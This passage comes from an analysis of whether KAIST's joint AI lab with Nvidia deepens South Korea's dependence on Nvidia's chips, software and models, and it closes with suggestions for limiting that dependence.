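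The argument also assumes that the lab replaces no Korean-controlled alternative. The evidence for this is good, because even the state's independent models run on Nvidia's GPUs. The lab's share of the country's GPUs is so small that refusing Nvidia's offer would barely have reduced Korea's dependence. The best reply is that universities influence what people learn to use next, which a count of GPUs doesn't measure.

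### The argument that it deepens dependence

Critics can point to the many organizations that already work with Nvidia. LG planned to use Nvidia's GPUs, data, NeMo development software and TensorRT-LLM, a program for running models faster, 장 reported. Seoul National University will also work with Nvidia's models, according to 송, and Naver Cloud helps develop them, ZDNet Korea reported. The joint lab adds KAIST's leading AI school to this list, and part of the spending returns to Nvidia. These undisputed facts show that Nvidia is hard to avoid, but a developer who uses its software for one project can still choose another supplier for the next.

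That freedom depends on how hard it is to switch to other chips, which is the argument's second premise. Programs written directly in CUDA need substantial changes to run on other makers' processors. Most AI researchers work in higher-level tools such as PyTorch, which support several kinds of chip, so switching is easier for them than it used to be. It is still difficult for large training runs, where small differences in software can waste weeks. Korea has alternatives to build on. Upstage works with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer, and the ministry praised this in the second evaluation. KAIST's 2024 agreement with Naver and Intel was also meant to produce software for a rival chip.

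The most serious premise is that somebody could use Korea's dependence on Nvidia against the country. Nvidia could raise prices or favour other customers, and the American government already restricts its sales to China. Korea is an American ally, and Nvidia also needs Korean companies. SK hynix is developing memory with Nvidia for future data centres, 장 reported. These ties make a complete cut-off unlikely, but they offer less protection against high prices or a long wait for new chips. If the collaboration ended, the lab would lose its GPU time as soon as the contract allowed, and its datasets would not make up for the loss.

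Both arguments apply to models. Korea could keep and modify its copies of Nemotron whatever Nvidia did next, so a factory's agent would keep working. But Nvidia decides what the next version contains and how it is licensed, and Korean researchers who only adapt finished models would lose practice in making them. The national programme exists partly to preserve that ability, so the government would be wrong to treat the joint lab as a substitute.

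The lab could limit its dependence on Nvidia fairly cheaply by testing every dataset on at least one Korean model as well as on Nemotron, and by publishing agent software that runs on more than one company's chips. Nvidia provides computing only on its own processors, so KAIST would need other funding to test the software on FuriosaAI's.
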